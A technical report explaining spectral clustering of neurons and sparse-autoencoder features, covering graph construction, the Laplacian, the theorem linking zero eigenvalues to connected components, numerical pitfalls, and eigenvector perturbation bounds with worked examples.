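# Spectral clustering of neurons, features and activations: exact and approximate groups

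## Similarity graphs of neurons, features and activations

Spectral clustering sorts objects into groups using only the similarity between each pair. It turns these similarities into a graph, writes the graph as a matrix, and finds the groups from a few of the matrix's eigenvectors. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) described it as one of the most popular modern clustering algorithms. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, have since used it to group neurons, the features of sparse autoencoders, or whole activation vectors.

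### Why researchers look for groups

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A neuron is a single entry of the vector in a layer whose design makes individual entries special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately.

Some neurons represent one recognisable thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give curve detectors in image models as an example, but add that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They explain this by superposition. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons if it gives each property a direction in the space of activation vectors and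 lets those directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, since one active property looks like faint activity in others, but the interference does little harm when each property occurs only rarely. In their smallest demonstration, a network with two dimensions and five properties to represent kept only the two most important when all five occurred often, and began to represent more when they became rare.

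A small invented example shows what this does to neurons. Take a layer with two neurons and three properties: text about contracts, with direction d₁ = (1, 0); mentions of Tuesday, with d₂ = (0.6, 0.8); and mentions of Wednesday, with d₃ = (0, 1). A sentence about signing a contract on Tuesday might produce the activation vector

2·d₁ + 1·d₂ = (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The first neuron has an activation of 2.6, with 2 coming from the contract and 0.6 from the Tuesday. Someone looking only at that neuron would see it activate on both contracts and Tuesdays, and would struggle to say what it is for.

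A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of firing strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and sums the results to rebuild the vector. A feature is one entry in this learned dictionary, and its learned direction is called its decoder direction. Training penalises reconstruction error and, in the common version, the sum of the firing strengths. The second penalty matters even in the toy example, because (2.6, 0.8) also equals 2.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₃, which would mean a contract on a Wednesday. The strengths in that reading sum to 3.4, while those in the correct reading, Tuesday, sum to 3 and so incur a smaller penalty.

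Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not simply relabelled neurons. Another language model wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict their activity. Its predictions were much more accurate for the features.

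A single feature is often a poor unit too. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and how finely a concept splits depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures in automated explanation, warns that splitting can undermine any later analysis that assumes one feature captures one whole concept.

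Some fragments are harder to recognise as belonging together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines more than 600 SAEs and describes "feature sharding", in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. One pair, from an SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M, consists of a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose". In the paper's sample, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Adding either feature's decoder direction to the model's activations likely had the same effect of raising the score for one particular next word. Someone who studies only one shard will attribute this effect to a context that has little to do with it.

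The problem is visible in image models. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows features for grass or a staircase with holes inside the region they should cover, because other features fire on neighbouring patches instead. Splitting may be close to unavoidable for concepts that vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B represent calendar years. Some features tracked the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others represented the decade. No single feature represented the year, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the group has geometric meaning.

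One response is to group the features after training. Mencattini and colleagues instead change the training so that neighbouring patches tend to share features. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", but consider it the best tool available until better dictionaries exist.

### From similarities to a graph

A similarity graph has one node for each object. An edge joins two nodes that are alike, and its nonnegative weight measures how alike they are. A weight of zero means there is no edge. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. A connected component is a set of nodes in which a path of edges links any two members and no edge leads out of the set.

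The rule that assigns the weights is the affinity. For features the most common choice is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions,

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|),

which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Zhang and Wang checked whether it tracks meaning by comparing it with the similarity of written explanations of the features. The two rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.42: a real relationship, and a loose one. Other affinities use the correlation between two neurons' activity, the distance between two activation vectors, or how often two features fire together. The choice can change the answer completely. The "the" and "whose" features have a decoder cosine of 0.74, so a graph of directions joins them strongly, while a graph of joint firing would hardly join them at all.

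In the toy example, all three directions have length 1, and the cosines are 0.6 between contracts and Tuesday, 0.8 between Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0 between contracts and Wednesday. Contracts and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.6 because three directions can't all be orthogonal in two dimensions, not because the two concepts are related. Such accidental overlaps are far smaller in real models, which have thousands of dimensions, but we should still expect some because of superposition.

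What happens to these small overlaps depends on how one builds the graph, and there are three usual ways.

The simplest similarity graph keeps all pairs and uses their similarities as edge weights. If every similarity is positive, the graph is connected whatever the data. The Gaussian similarity, exp(−distance²/2σ²), always gives a connected graph because it gets very small at long range but never reaches zero. Cosines can be negative, but the standard theory of the Laplacian assumes weights of zero or more. Setting negative cosines to zero removes those edges. Rescaling all cosines, say to (1 + cos)/2, gives almost every pair a positive weight and so rules out separate components from the start.

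A second way is to link each node to its k nearest neighbours. This relation need not be mutual, so there are two versions of the graph. The first links two nodes if either is among the other's k nearest, and the mutual version links them only if both are. In the toy example with k = 1, the nearest neighbour of contracts is Tuesday, while Tuesday and Wednesday are each other's nearest neighbours. The first version therefore links contracts to Tuesday and Tuesday to Wednesday, and the mutual version keeps only the link between Tuesday and Wednesday.

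The last option is to keep only pairs above a threshold (or, for distances, below one). A threshold of 0.5 leaves the toy graph in one piece, 0.7 cuts contracts off, and 0.9 isolates every node. The choice of threshold also matters at full scale. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) joined each feature of an SAE on the language model Mistral 7B to its two nearest neighbours, deleted edges below a cosine threshold, and took the connected components as groups. Low thresholds lumped the features together and high ones left each by itself, so they could find the group for days of the week only at thresholds in between.

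Whether a similarity graph can split into disconnected groups depends largely on how it is built. A disconnected graph shows that the chosen rule left no edges between two groups, which is weaker than showing that the groups are separate in the network.

Sources disagree about which graph to use. Von Luxburg suggests starting with the either-way nearest-neighbour graph, which in her experience is the least vulnerable to badly chosen parameters. She advises making it connected, or at least giving it clearly fewer components than the number of groups sought. If it has more components than that, spectral clustering will just return components, which may be accidental. *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) reports numerical tests in which the either-way and all-pairs graphs did clearly worse than threshold and mutual-neighbour graphs. *Optimal construction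 of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (2009) treats the graph's components as the clusters, after discarding those too small to trust.

Part of the conflict has a mathematical cause. In *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction*, Maier, von Luxburg and Hein (2011) studied how much edge weight a cut severs when it divides a cloud of data points in two, as the number of points grows. On an unweighted threshold graph, this weight depends on the square of the density of points along the cut. On an unweighted nearest-neighbour graph in d dimensions, it depends on the density to the power 1 − 1/d, so a cut through a crowded region severs relatively less weight. The best cut can therefore differ between the two graphs however much data there is, and Maier and colleagues found that spectral clustering gave systematically different groups on finite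 samples as well.

### The Laplacian and its eigenvectors

Put the edge weights into a square table W, with one row and one column per node, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a second table D. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. For the toy graph with all three cosines as weights, and the nodes in the order contracts, Tuesday, Wednesday:

```
        W                  D                  L = D − W
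 0     0.6   0       0.6   0     0        0.6  −0.6   0
 0.6   0     0.8     0     1.4   0       −0.6   1.4  −0.8
 0     0.8   0       0     0     0.8      0    −0.8   0.8
```

Tuesday has degree 1.4 because it has two edges, 0.6 and 0.8. Every row of L sums to zero.

The matrix L acts on a list f that gives each node i a number fᵢ. Entry i of the product Lf is the sum of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) over all nodes j, which is the weighted total of the differences between node i's number and its neighbours' numbers. The entries are small when linked nodes have similar numbers.

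An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Eigenvectors of the Laplacian with low eigenvalues change little across strong edges, so any large changes in them must fall where the graph is weakly linked, which makes them informative about groups. The toy graph has eigenvalues 0, 0.68 and 2.12. The eigenvector for 0 is the constant list (1, 1, 1). The eigenvector for 0.68 is roughly (1, −0.13, −0.87), with contracts on one side of zero and both weekdays on the other.

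Many implementations use a normalised Laplacian, such as D⁻¹L, which divides each row by the node's degree. Normalising makes little difference if all nodes have about the same degree. When degrees vary widely, the normalised and unnormalised Laplacians can give different clusters, and von Luxburg prefers the normalised one.

### From eigenvectors to groups

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an affinity and compute it for every pair of objects.
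2. Build the graph by one of the three constructions, which gives W.
3. Compute the Laplacian.
4. Find the first k eigenvectors, those with the k smallest eigenvalues, and set them side by side as columns. Each node now has a row of k numbers.
5. Run k-means on the rows. Nodes whose rows end up in the same cluster form a group.

K-means places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Its result can depend on where the centres start. Von Luxburg sees nothing principled in using it here, because almost any method will find the groups if the eigenvectors have separated them well. The user also has to choose k, and a common guide is the eigengap, the jump between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. In the toy graph the larger jump comes after the second eigenvalue,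 which suggests two groups.

With k = 2, the first column is constant, so only the second separates the groups. K-means puts −0.13 with −0.87 and leaves 1 alone, which groups Tuesday with Wednesday. A threshold of 0.7 would have given the same two groups by deleting the contracts edge. The graph would then have two connected components and its Laplacian would have two zero eigenvalues. These two counts are equal for every graph with non-negative weights. Such groups are exact components, and finding them involves no estimate.

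With the 0.6 edge included, the graph is connected and exact recovery is not guaranteed, but k-means still recovered the intended groups exactly. If that weight is raised to 0.85 and the others stay the same, k-means groups Tuesday with contracts, and the result is only approximate, with one member misplaced. The error is easy to see in an invented example, but nobody has a list of the right groups for a trained model.

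The neighbourhoods of real features suggest how often this will matter. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite farther out, and then tourist sights in France and Scotland, which were less related still. They saw several distinct clusters around a feature for immunology, but no clean separation around one for inner conflict. A threshold can split any of these neighbourhoods into exact components, even where there are no clear boundaries. If the weak edges are kept, we need to know how weak they must be, relative to the edges within groups, for the eigenvectors to recover the correct groups exactly, and how many members are misassigned when the edges are stronger than that.

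## The exact case: zero eigenvalues and connected components

For any graph with symmetric, non-negative weights, the number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of connected components. The null space of L, the set of vectors it sends to zero, consists of all linear combinations of the components' indicator vectors, where a component's indicator vector is 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere.

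Guglielmi and Sicilia (2023), in *A low rank ODE for spectral clustering stability*, present this theorem as the reason spectral clustering works, and it predates most uses of the method. Fiedler (1973), in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs*, observed that the second-smallest eigenvalue for an unweighted graph is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and named that eigenvalue the algebraic connectivity. Mohar (1991), in *The Laplacian Spectrum of Graphs*, credits several authors with the full result, that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components, and notes that their proofs carry over to non-negative weights. Machine-learning researchers popularized the eigenvectors around 2000, and von Luxburg later set out the theorem for all three Laplacians they used.

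### The proof

The proof rests on a formula for a single number, f′Lf. To get this number, multiply each entry of Lf by the matching entry of f and add up the results. The formula is

f′Lf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The sum includes each edge twice, once in each direction, hence the ½. To derive it, start from L = D − W, which gives

f′Lf = Σᵢ dᵢfᵢ² − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ.

The degree dᵢ is the sum of wᵢⱼ over j, so the first term equals Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼfᵢ². Because wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, it also equals Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ². Replacing the first term with the average of these two sums turns the right-hand side into ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ² − 2fᵢfⱼ + fⱼ²), which is the formula.

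Four short steps remain:

1. No eigenvalue is negative. If Lf = λf, then f′Lf = λΣfᵢ². The left side is a sum of terms that are zero or more, and Σfᵢ² is positive, so λ is zero or more.
2. Every null vector is constant on each component. If Lf = 0, then f′Lf = 0, and a sum of non-negative terms vanishes only if every term does. So fᵢ = fⱼ wherever wᵢⱼ is positive. Following a path edge by edge extends the equality to the whole component.
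3. Every indicator vector is a null vector. Entry i of Lf is the sum of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). An edge has either both ends in a given component or neither, so the indicator vector has no differences across edges.
4. The null space has one dimension per component. By step 2, every null vector is a combination of the indicator vectors. No two indicator vectors overlap, so none of them is a combination of the others. For a symmetric matrix, the dimension of the null space is the number of zero eigenvalues.

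For unweighted graphs, the matrix-tree theorem also shows that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components. A spanning tree is a set of edges that links all the nodes without forming a loop, and by the theorem a graph with n nodes has λ₂λ₃⋯λₙ/n of them. A connected graph has at least one spanning tree, so λ₁ is its only zero eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a disconnected graph are those of its components combined, so k components give k zeros. *The Laplacian Spectrum of a Graph II* cites the matrix-tree theorem for an equivalent fact, that the rank of L is n minus the number of components.

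### Two separate triangles

Take six nodes that form two triangles, with weight 1 on every edge and no edge between the triangles:

```
L =   2  −1  −1   0   0   0
     −1   2  −1   0   0   0
     −1  −1   2   0   0   0
      0   0   0   2  −1  −1
      0   0   0  −1   2  −1
      0   0   0  −1  −1   2
```

Each triangle has its own block in the Laplacian, which equals 3I − J, where I is the identity matrix and J has a 1 in every position. Multiplying (1, 1, 1) by J triples it, so the block sends that vector to zero. If a vector's entries sum to zero, as in (1, −1, 0) or (1, 1, −2), J sends it to zero, so the block multiplies it by 3. Each triangle therefore contributes the eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, and the whole graph has 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. These sum to 12, which matches the total of the degrees, as it must for any Laplacian.

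The eigenvalue 3 follows from a general result in Fiedler's paper that the second eigenvalue of an unweighted graph is n if all n nodes are linked to one another. The clear eigengap after the second eigenvalue correctly suggests two groups.

### Rotated eigenvectors and identical rows

The two indicator vectors, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), are one basis for the null space, and a computer may return another. Eigenvector solvers normally return perpendicular vectors of length 1. Scaled to that length, the indicator vectors have entries 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two more perpendicular null vectors of length 1, which are just as correct. A rotation by 30 degrees gives:

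| | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Each node of triangle one | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| Each node of triangle two | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Neither column is an indicator vector any more, but all three members of a triangle still have the same row. This holds for any number of components, because every null vector is constant on each component. Rotation also preserves distances, so the rows of different components stay as far apart as before. K-means therefore has only k distinct points to cluster, however many nodes there are. It can still fail if two centres start on the same point and leave another component without one. *On Spectral Clustering* (Ng, Jordan and Weiss, 2001) avoids this by choosing each new starting centre to be as nearly perpendicular as possible to those already chosen.

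A rotation by 45 degrees makes one of the two eigenvectors constant, so the groups can't be seen from that vector alone. Ng and colleagues advise "considerable caution" in interpreting individual eigenvectors, since small changes to the data or a different solver can rotate them. Only the space that the eigenvectors span together is stable. A researcher therefore can't attach a meaning to each group of neurons or features by labelling the eigenvectors one by one.

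Champion, Blazère and colleagues (2020) show how to undo the rotation in *Robust spectral clustering using LASSO regularization*. The vector with the fewest non-zero entries in the space is the indicator vector of the smallest component. Searching again among the vectors perpendicular to it gives the next smallest, and so on. That search is very hard computationally, so they minimise the sum of absolute values instead, which requires one known member of each component. They wanted to recover groups after random changes to the edges. When the components are exact, comparing rows is enough.

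### The normalised Laplacians

The normalised Laplacian D⁻¹L is called L_rw, where "rw" stands for random walk. It has the same eigenvalues as its symmetric counterpart, L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2). If every node has positive degree, the number of zero eigenvalues of each matrix is again the number of connected components.

L_rw has the same null space as L, because multiplying by D⁻¹ only divides each entry of Lf by a positive degree, so the result is zero exactly when Lf is. For L_sym, let g = D^(1/2)f. Then L_sym g = D^(−1/2)Lf, which is also zero exactly when Lf is. The null vectors of L_sym are therefore combinations of the indicator vectors with each entry multiplied by the square root of the node's degree. The nonzero eigenvalues change. Every node in the triangles has degree 2, so the normalised eigenvalues are 0, 0 and four copies of 1.5.

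The square root matters when degrees are unequal. Suppose a component consists of a hub with 100 neighbours, each linked only to the hub by an edge of weight 1. In the null vector of L_sym for that component, the hub has an entry ten times as large as its neighbours. The rows of the hub and its neighbours now differ in length, though they still point in the same direction. Ng and colleagues, who use this Laplacian, therefore rescale each row to length 1 before k-means. In the exact case all members of a component then coincide, and rows from different components are at right angles. (Their matrix is D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), which is I − L_sym, so their algorithm takes the largest eigenvalues and the zeros appear as ones.)

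Von Luxburg prefers L_rw because its null space contains the indicator vectors without correction. Stanković, Mandic and colleagues write in *Graph Signal Processing* (2019) that people rarely use L_rw because it is not symmetric. The choice matters little in practice, because a solver for symmetric matrices can compute the eigenvectors of L_sym, and dividing each entry by the square root of its node's degree gives the eigenvectors of L_rw.

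### What breaks without each condition

Step 2 of the proof can fail when weights are negative, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, a chain of three nodes with two edges of weight 1, plus an edge of weight −w between its ends, has eigenvalues 0, 1 − 2w and 3. At w = 0.5 this connected graph has two zero eigenvalues, and the extra null vector, (1, 0, −1), does not describe a component. Above w = 0.5, the eigenvalue 1 − 2w is negative, so it comes first when a program computes the smallest eigenvalues.

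The value 0.5 follows from a general rule. Zelazo and Bürger (2014), in *On the Definiteness of the Weighted Laplacian*, treat each edge as a resistor whose resistance is 1 divided by its weight. If the positive edges connect the whole graph and there is a single negative edge, no eigenvalue is negative as long as the size of the negative weight is at most 1/R, where R is the resistance between that edge's two ends through the positive edges. The chain has R = 2, which gives the limit of 0.5.

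There is no such margin if only negative edges connect the groups. Let f be the indicator vector of one group. Then f′Lf is the total weight of the edges leaving the group, which is negative, so L has a negative eigenvalue however small those weights are. *On the Robustness of Uncertain Consensus Networks* (2014) proves a general version of this. *The spectral index of signed Laplacians and their structural stability* (Bronski, DeVille and Koutsaki, 2015) shows what usually happens when the negative weights are small. If the positive edges form c components and the negative edges join them up, L has one zero eigenvalue and c − 1 negative ones. The number of components is therefore still the number of eigenvalues that are zero or negative, but counting only the zeros would give one component. With larger negative weights, knowing only which nodes are connected and the signs of the edges may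 barely narrow down these counts. *Synchrony patterns in Laplacian networks* (2023) derives bounds from that information, and for some graphs with n nodes the upper and lower bounds are n − 1 apart. These results matter when negative cosines or correlations are kept as edge weights.

A nearest-neighbour graph can have an asymmetric W. Suppose two groups of three list only their own members, and a seventh node lists one member of each group. If we don't make W symmetric, L has two zero eigenvalues, even though all seven nodes are connected if we ignore edge directions. The null vectors are constant on each group of three, and the seventh node's entry is halfway between the two values, so its row matches neither group. Eigenvalues can also be complex when W is not symmetric, which is why *On Eigenvalues of Laplacian Matrix for a Class of Directed Signed Graphs* (2017) gives its results in terms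 of their real parts. The either-way and mutual rules both make W symmetric.

The weights between groups must be exactly zero. One positive link, however weak, merges two components and removes one zero eigenvalue. Mohar shows that adding an edge leaves each eigenvalue between its old value and the old value of the next eigenvalue up, so one link can't remove more than one zero. If all the groups become linked, the only null vectors are constant, and any information about the groups must come from eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues.

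Those eigenvectors may still be good enough to find the clusters. Von Luxburg drew 200 numbers from a mixture of four bell curves and built two graphs from them. Linking each number to its ten nearest neighbours gave four components and four zero eigenvalues. Joining all pairs with Gaussian weights gave a connected graph with only one zero eigenvalue. K-means on the first four eigenvectors found the four correct clusters in both graphs. By this report's definitions, the nearest-neighbour graph had exact components, while the connected graph was a case of exact recovery, which the theorem does not cover.

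The components identified by the theorem may also not match the groups a researcher had in mind. An intended group made up of two disconnected pieces counts as two components, so Ng and colleagues require each cluster to be internally connected.

Finally, the eigenvectors have to come from the Laplacian, not the table of weights W. For example, a graph might consist of a chain of four nodes with weight 1 on each edge and a separate pair joined by a weight of 0.5. The three largest eigenvalues of W are then 1.62, 0.62 and 0.5, and the first two both come from the chain, so the top two eigenvectors of W miss the pair. The Laplacian has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each component, so its first two eigenvectors cover both.

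### Finding components by graph search

In the exact case, a graph search finds the same components more simply. It starts at any node, marks that node and its neighbours, then marks their neighbours, and continues until it finds no new nodes. The nodes marked in this pass form one component. The search then restarts from any unmarked node, until none remain.

This search visits each node once and checks each edge twice. It doesn't need k-means, a rotation or a choice of k. A typical eigenvector solver for large graphs repeatedly multiplies vectors by L, and each multiplication uses every edge. When the groups are exact components, the spectral method therefore finds the same groups with a longer calculation and more ways to go wrong. Engels and colleagues took the components of a thresholded graph as their groups of features, so they didn't need eigenvectors.

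Spectral clustering has to be justified by its results on connected graphs, where a search for connected components returns everything as one group. Raising the threshold until the graph splits is an unreliable alternative. Ng and colleagues tried this on points arranged in three joined circles, tuning the threshold to give three components, but one component was a single point. On the same points, their spectral algorithm found the grouping a person would choose.

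### Isolated nodes

A node without edges is a component by itself, so it adds one zero eigenvalue. In a graph of SAE features, the most common example is a dead feature, which never fires and so has no edges in a co-firing graph. It may well have edges in a graph of decoder directions, because it still has a direction. Live features can also be isolated if the edge threshold is high or if they have no mutual nearest neighbours.

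Suppose a co-firing graph has 10,000 features, of which 300 are dead and the rest form five components of 1,940 features each. L then has 305 zero eigenvalues. A researcher looking for the five real groups who asks for five eigenvectors will get five arbitrary vectors from a 305-dimensional space. Members of a component still share a row, but k-means must fit 305 different rows into five clusters. A unit-length indicator vector has an entry of 1 for a dead feature but only about 0.02 for a member of a large component, so the rows of the five large components typically all lie close to the origin, where k-means is likely to merge them, while the rows of the dead features are scattered much farther out.

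Isolated nodes cause an additional problem for normalised Laplacians, because their degree is zero and D⁻¹ divides by the degree. A common fix is to replace the undefined entry with zero, but two otherwise equivalent formulas for L_sym then give different results. D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2) gives an isolated node an eigenvalue of 0, while I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2) gives it an eigenvalue of 1, so the count of zero eigenvalues misses the node. It's safest to remove isolated nodes before computing anything and report them separately.

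### What counts as zero on a computer

Computers round numbers, so an eigenvalue that should be zero usually comes out as something like 10⁻¹⁵, and sometimes as slightly negative. The error grows with the largest eigenvalue, which can be up to twice the largest degree. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, an error of around 10⁻⁴ is plausible in a graph with degrees near 1,000. In practice, we count eigenvalues below some tolerance as zero, but a connected graph can also have nonzero eigenvalues that small.

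A very weak link between two groups can make the second eigenvalue nearly zero, and so can a link of ordinary strength if the graph is large. If the links between two groups of sizes a and b have total weight c, the second eigenvalue is at most c(1/a + 1/b), which follows from putting the two-group split into the formula for f′Lf. For two groups of a million features joined by one edge of weight 0.5, this bound is 10⁻⁶, so with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ we would count the groups as separate.

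A connected graph can have eigenvalues very close to zero even when all its edges are equally strong. According to Mohar's survey, a chain of n nodes with unit weights has eigenvalues 4 sin²(πi/2n), for i from 0 to n − 1. With 10,000 nodes, the first five are 0, 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Counting the eigenvalues below a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would give four components, although the graph has only one.

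Rounding can also disconnect a graph. Standard double precision can't represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the Gaussian similarity of two points more than about 39σ apart rounds to zero. Solvers can also miscount the zero eigenvalues. The Lanczos method, which is popular for large sparse matrices, may miss some copies of a repeated eigenvalue if it starts from a single vector.

A graph search on the stored weights finds the connected components without a numerical tolerance, because it only checks whether each weight is positive. If L has more near-zero eigenvalues than there are components, the extra ones come from weak links or long, thin stretches within a component.

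## Weak links between groups: how far the eigenvectors move

One positive edge between two components removes a zero eigenvalue, but it may barely change the eigenvectors. Perturbation theory studies how eigenvalues and eigenvectors respond to small changes in a matrix, and it is one of the main justifications for using spectral clustering on a connected graph. Suppose a similarity graph has k intended groups, and let L be its Laplacian after deleting every edge between groups. The Laplacian of the full graph is L + H, where H is the Laplacian of the deleted edges alone. The first k eigenvectors of L span the space of the groups' indicator vectors. Adding H rotates that space by some angle, and clustering still recovers the groups if the angle is small enough.

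### The Davis–Kahan bound

Davis and Kahan (1969), in *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces*, published limits on such angles, and later work usually cites their longer paper of 1970. For the graph above, the bound is

sin θ ≤ ‖H‖ / δ.

Here θ is the largest angle between any vector in the old space and the new space. The size of the disturbance, ‖H‖, is the largest factor by which H stretches any vector. The denominator δ is the eigengap of L, λₖ₊₁ − λₖ, which equals λₖ₊₁ because the first k eigenvalues are zero.

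The general theorem covers all symmetric matrices and is hard to prove, but for added edges a short argument is enough:

1. Let u be a combination of the indicator vectors with length 1. Since Lu = 0, we have (L + H)u = Hu.
2. Split u into a part p that lies in the new space and a part q perpendicular to it. The length of q is the sine of the angle between u and the new space.
3. The matrix L + H stretches q by at least its own (k+1)-th eigenvalue, and it keeps the images of p and q perpendicular. So the length of Hu is at least that eigenvalue times the length of q.
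4. Adding edges never lowers an eigenvalue, so the (k+1)-th eigenvalue of L + H is at least δ. The length of q is therefore at most |Hu|/δ, which is at most ‖H‖/δ.

‖H‖ is at most twice the largest total weight that any one node has to other groups. The eigenvalues of L are those of the separate groups combined, so δ is the smallest second eigenvalue of any group. One internally loosely connected group is enough to make δ small and the bound useless for all the groups. Ng and colleagues explain that this is reasonable because, if one of three intended groups consists of two well-separated halves, the data look like four groups, and no algorithm could determine which two the researcher meant to merge.

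### Two triangles joined by one edge

Take the two triangles from the exact case, with weight 1 on each of their edges, and add one edge of weight e between a corner of the first and a corner of the second. By symmetry, the second eigenvector has the form (a, a, b, −b, −a, −a), where b and −b belong to the two joined corners. Putting this into the eigenvalue equation gives b = (1 − λ)a and

λ² − (3 + 2e)λ + 2e = 0,

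and the smaller root is the second eigenvalue. The disturbance has size 2e and the eigengap of the separate triangles is 3, so the bound is 2e/3.

| Weight e | Second eigenvalue | b/a | Sine of the rotation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 6.7 |

The second eigenvalue is above zero for every positive e, so the theorem about connected components gives only one group. But at e = 0.1 the eigenvector is still within two degrees of the ideal one, and its signs separate the triangles perfectly.

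The signs stay correct for every e, because the smaller root is always below 1, so b has the same sign as a. But above e ≈ 7.7, the joined corners are so close to zero that the two-cluster split with the smallest k-means error puts one of them with the wrong triangle. It's hard to call this a mistake, since by then the link is almost eight times as strong as any edge inside a triangle.

The bound is about twice the true value at e = 0.1. Part of the slack comes from ‖H‖, which measures how much H stretches the vector it stretches most. That vector is concentrated on the two joined corners, while the ideal eigenvector is spread over all six nodes. If we stop at |Hu|/δ in the last step of the proof, the bound falls to 0.038. According to *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2015), the original theorem had a smaller numerator of this kind, and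 statisticians replaced it with the full size of the disturbance because that is easier to work with.

### From a small angle to correct groups

A small angle θ between the actual and ideal second eigenvectors limits how many nodes can end up in the wrong group. Suppose the two groups have equal size, so that the ideal eigenvector has entries of ±1/√n. A unit vector with m wrong signs has a cosine of at most √(1 − m/n) with the ideal one, so the sine is at least √(m/n). The share of misplaced nodes is therefore at most sin²θ.

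With six nodes, a sign can be wrong only if the sine is at least 0.41. The Davis–Kahan bound stays below 0.41 up to e ≈ 0.61, which proves that the signs recover both triangles exactly in that range. The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for a million features. A sine of 0.03 allows up to 900 misplaced features, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones or show whether there are any.

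Ruling out every error requires tracking each entry of the eigenvector separately. *Entrywise Eigenvector Analysis of Random Matrices with Low Expected Rank* (2017) does this for random graphs with two equal groups, using the weight table W instead of the Laplacian. Let u* be the ideal eigenvector and λ* its eigenvalue. The actual eigenvector is closer to Wu*/λ* than to u*. Entry i of Wu* is, up to scaling, the total weight from node i to its own group minus its total weight to the other group, so a node's sign depends mainly on its own edges. *Unified ℓ₂→∞ Eigenspace Perturbation Theory for Symmetric Random Matrices* (2019) shows that the signs recover the split exactly if, at every node, this difference in weight has the right sign and its absolute value is larger than the remaining approximation error. *Multi-kernel spectral clustering* (2026) extends entrywise bounds to graphs built from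 similarity functions such as the Gaussian, and its conditions still involve the eigengap.

The ideal eigenvectors of the symmetric normalised Laplacian, L_sym, have small entries at nodes of low degree. In a group whose degrees sum to 100, a node of degree 0.01 has an entry of 0.01, so an error of 0.03 would be three times as large as the entry. Rescaling each row to length 1, as Ng and colleagues do, magnifies the error along with the entry. von Luxburg concludes that the perturbation argument works well for L and L_rw, but that L_sym requires caution when some degrees are very low. She adds that one could regard such nodes as outliers anyway.

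### The conditions of Ng, Jordan and Weiss

Ng and colleagues used perturbation theory to prove a guarantee for their whole procedure up to the k-means step. They split the affinities into an ideal part within clusters and a disturbance between clusters, and made four assumptions:

- Each cluster is hard to cut in two. Formally, the second-largest eigenvalue of its own normalised weight matrix is at most 1 − δ. This is the same as requiring that a random walk confined to the cluster soon forgets where it started.
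- The affinities between any two clusters are small compared with the degrees of the nodes they join. A number ε₁ measures how small.
- Every node has much less total affinity to other clusters than to its own, as measured by ε₂.
- No node is much less connected to its cluster than the cluster's average node.

The two error terms combine into ε = √(k(k−1)ε₁ + kε₂²). If δ > (2 + √2)ε, the rows of the rescaled eigenvector table lie near k points at right angles to one another, one for each true cluster. The guarantee limits only the average squared distance from these points, so a few rows may still be far from their cluster's point.

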